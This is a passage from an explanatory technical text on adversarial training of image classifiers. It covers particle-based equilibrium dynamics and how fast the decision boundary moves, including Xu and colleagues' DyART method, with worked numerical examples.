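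García Trillos and García Trillos prove that large clouds follow the limiting equations. Under regularity conditions, solutions of these equations approach an approximate Nash equilibrium over long times, even for some losses that are neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation. This is possible because clouds can represent randomised choices. For example, at the equilibrium of the game $(\theta-\delta)^2$, half of the attacker's particles are at 0, half are at 1, and every network is at $1/2$.

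Conditions are necessary because particles that only move can get stuck. Suppose 60% of the attacker's particles start below the networks and 40% above. The particles move to 0 and 1, and the networks settle at the average, 0.4. The attacker would gain by moving particles from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 0 pushes them outwards, so they stay. If the dynamics also transfer weight from particles with a low loss to those with a high loss, the shares even out and the networks move to $1/2$.

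The result also concerns a collection of networks, whereas a user normally wants only one. Each example needs several perturbations, which multiplies the memory ATTA already requires.

### How fast does the decision boundary move?

One can also follow the interaction by tracking each example's distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Xu and colleagues did this in a 2023 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Let $M(\theta, x)$ be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let $\hat x$ be the point on the boundary closest to a correctly classified example, so that $M(\theta, \hat x) = 0$. If the weights move with velocity $\dot\theta$, the boundary moves away from the example at speed

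$$\frac{\nabla_\theta M(\theta, \hat x)\cdot\dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x M(\theta, \hat x)\|_1}$$

when we measure distance in the maximum norm. The numerator is the rate at which the score margin rises at the old boundary point. Dividing by the slope in the input converts that rate into a distance.

A single update can move the boundary away from one example and towards another. In the two-weight logistic model, the first update on $(0.4, 0.3)$ increases that example's distance to the boundary from 0.167 to 0.251. For another example of the same class at $(0.1, -0.4)$, the distance falls from 0.200 to 0.164. The second example was further from the boundary than the first before the update, but is now closer and so easier to attack.

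Xu and colleagues found such conflicts during adversarial training of neural networks: the boundary moved away from some vulnerable examples and towards others. A falling average loss can hide this. Their training method, DyART, directly increases the distances from examples to the boundary, prioritising the smallest, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. In a network, however, finding $\hat x$ requires a separate search. If the search stops at a boundary point that isn't the closest, the formula gives the speed of the wrong part of the boundary.
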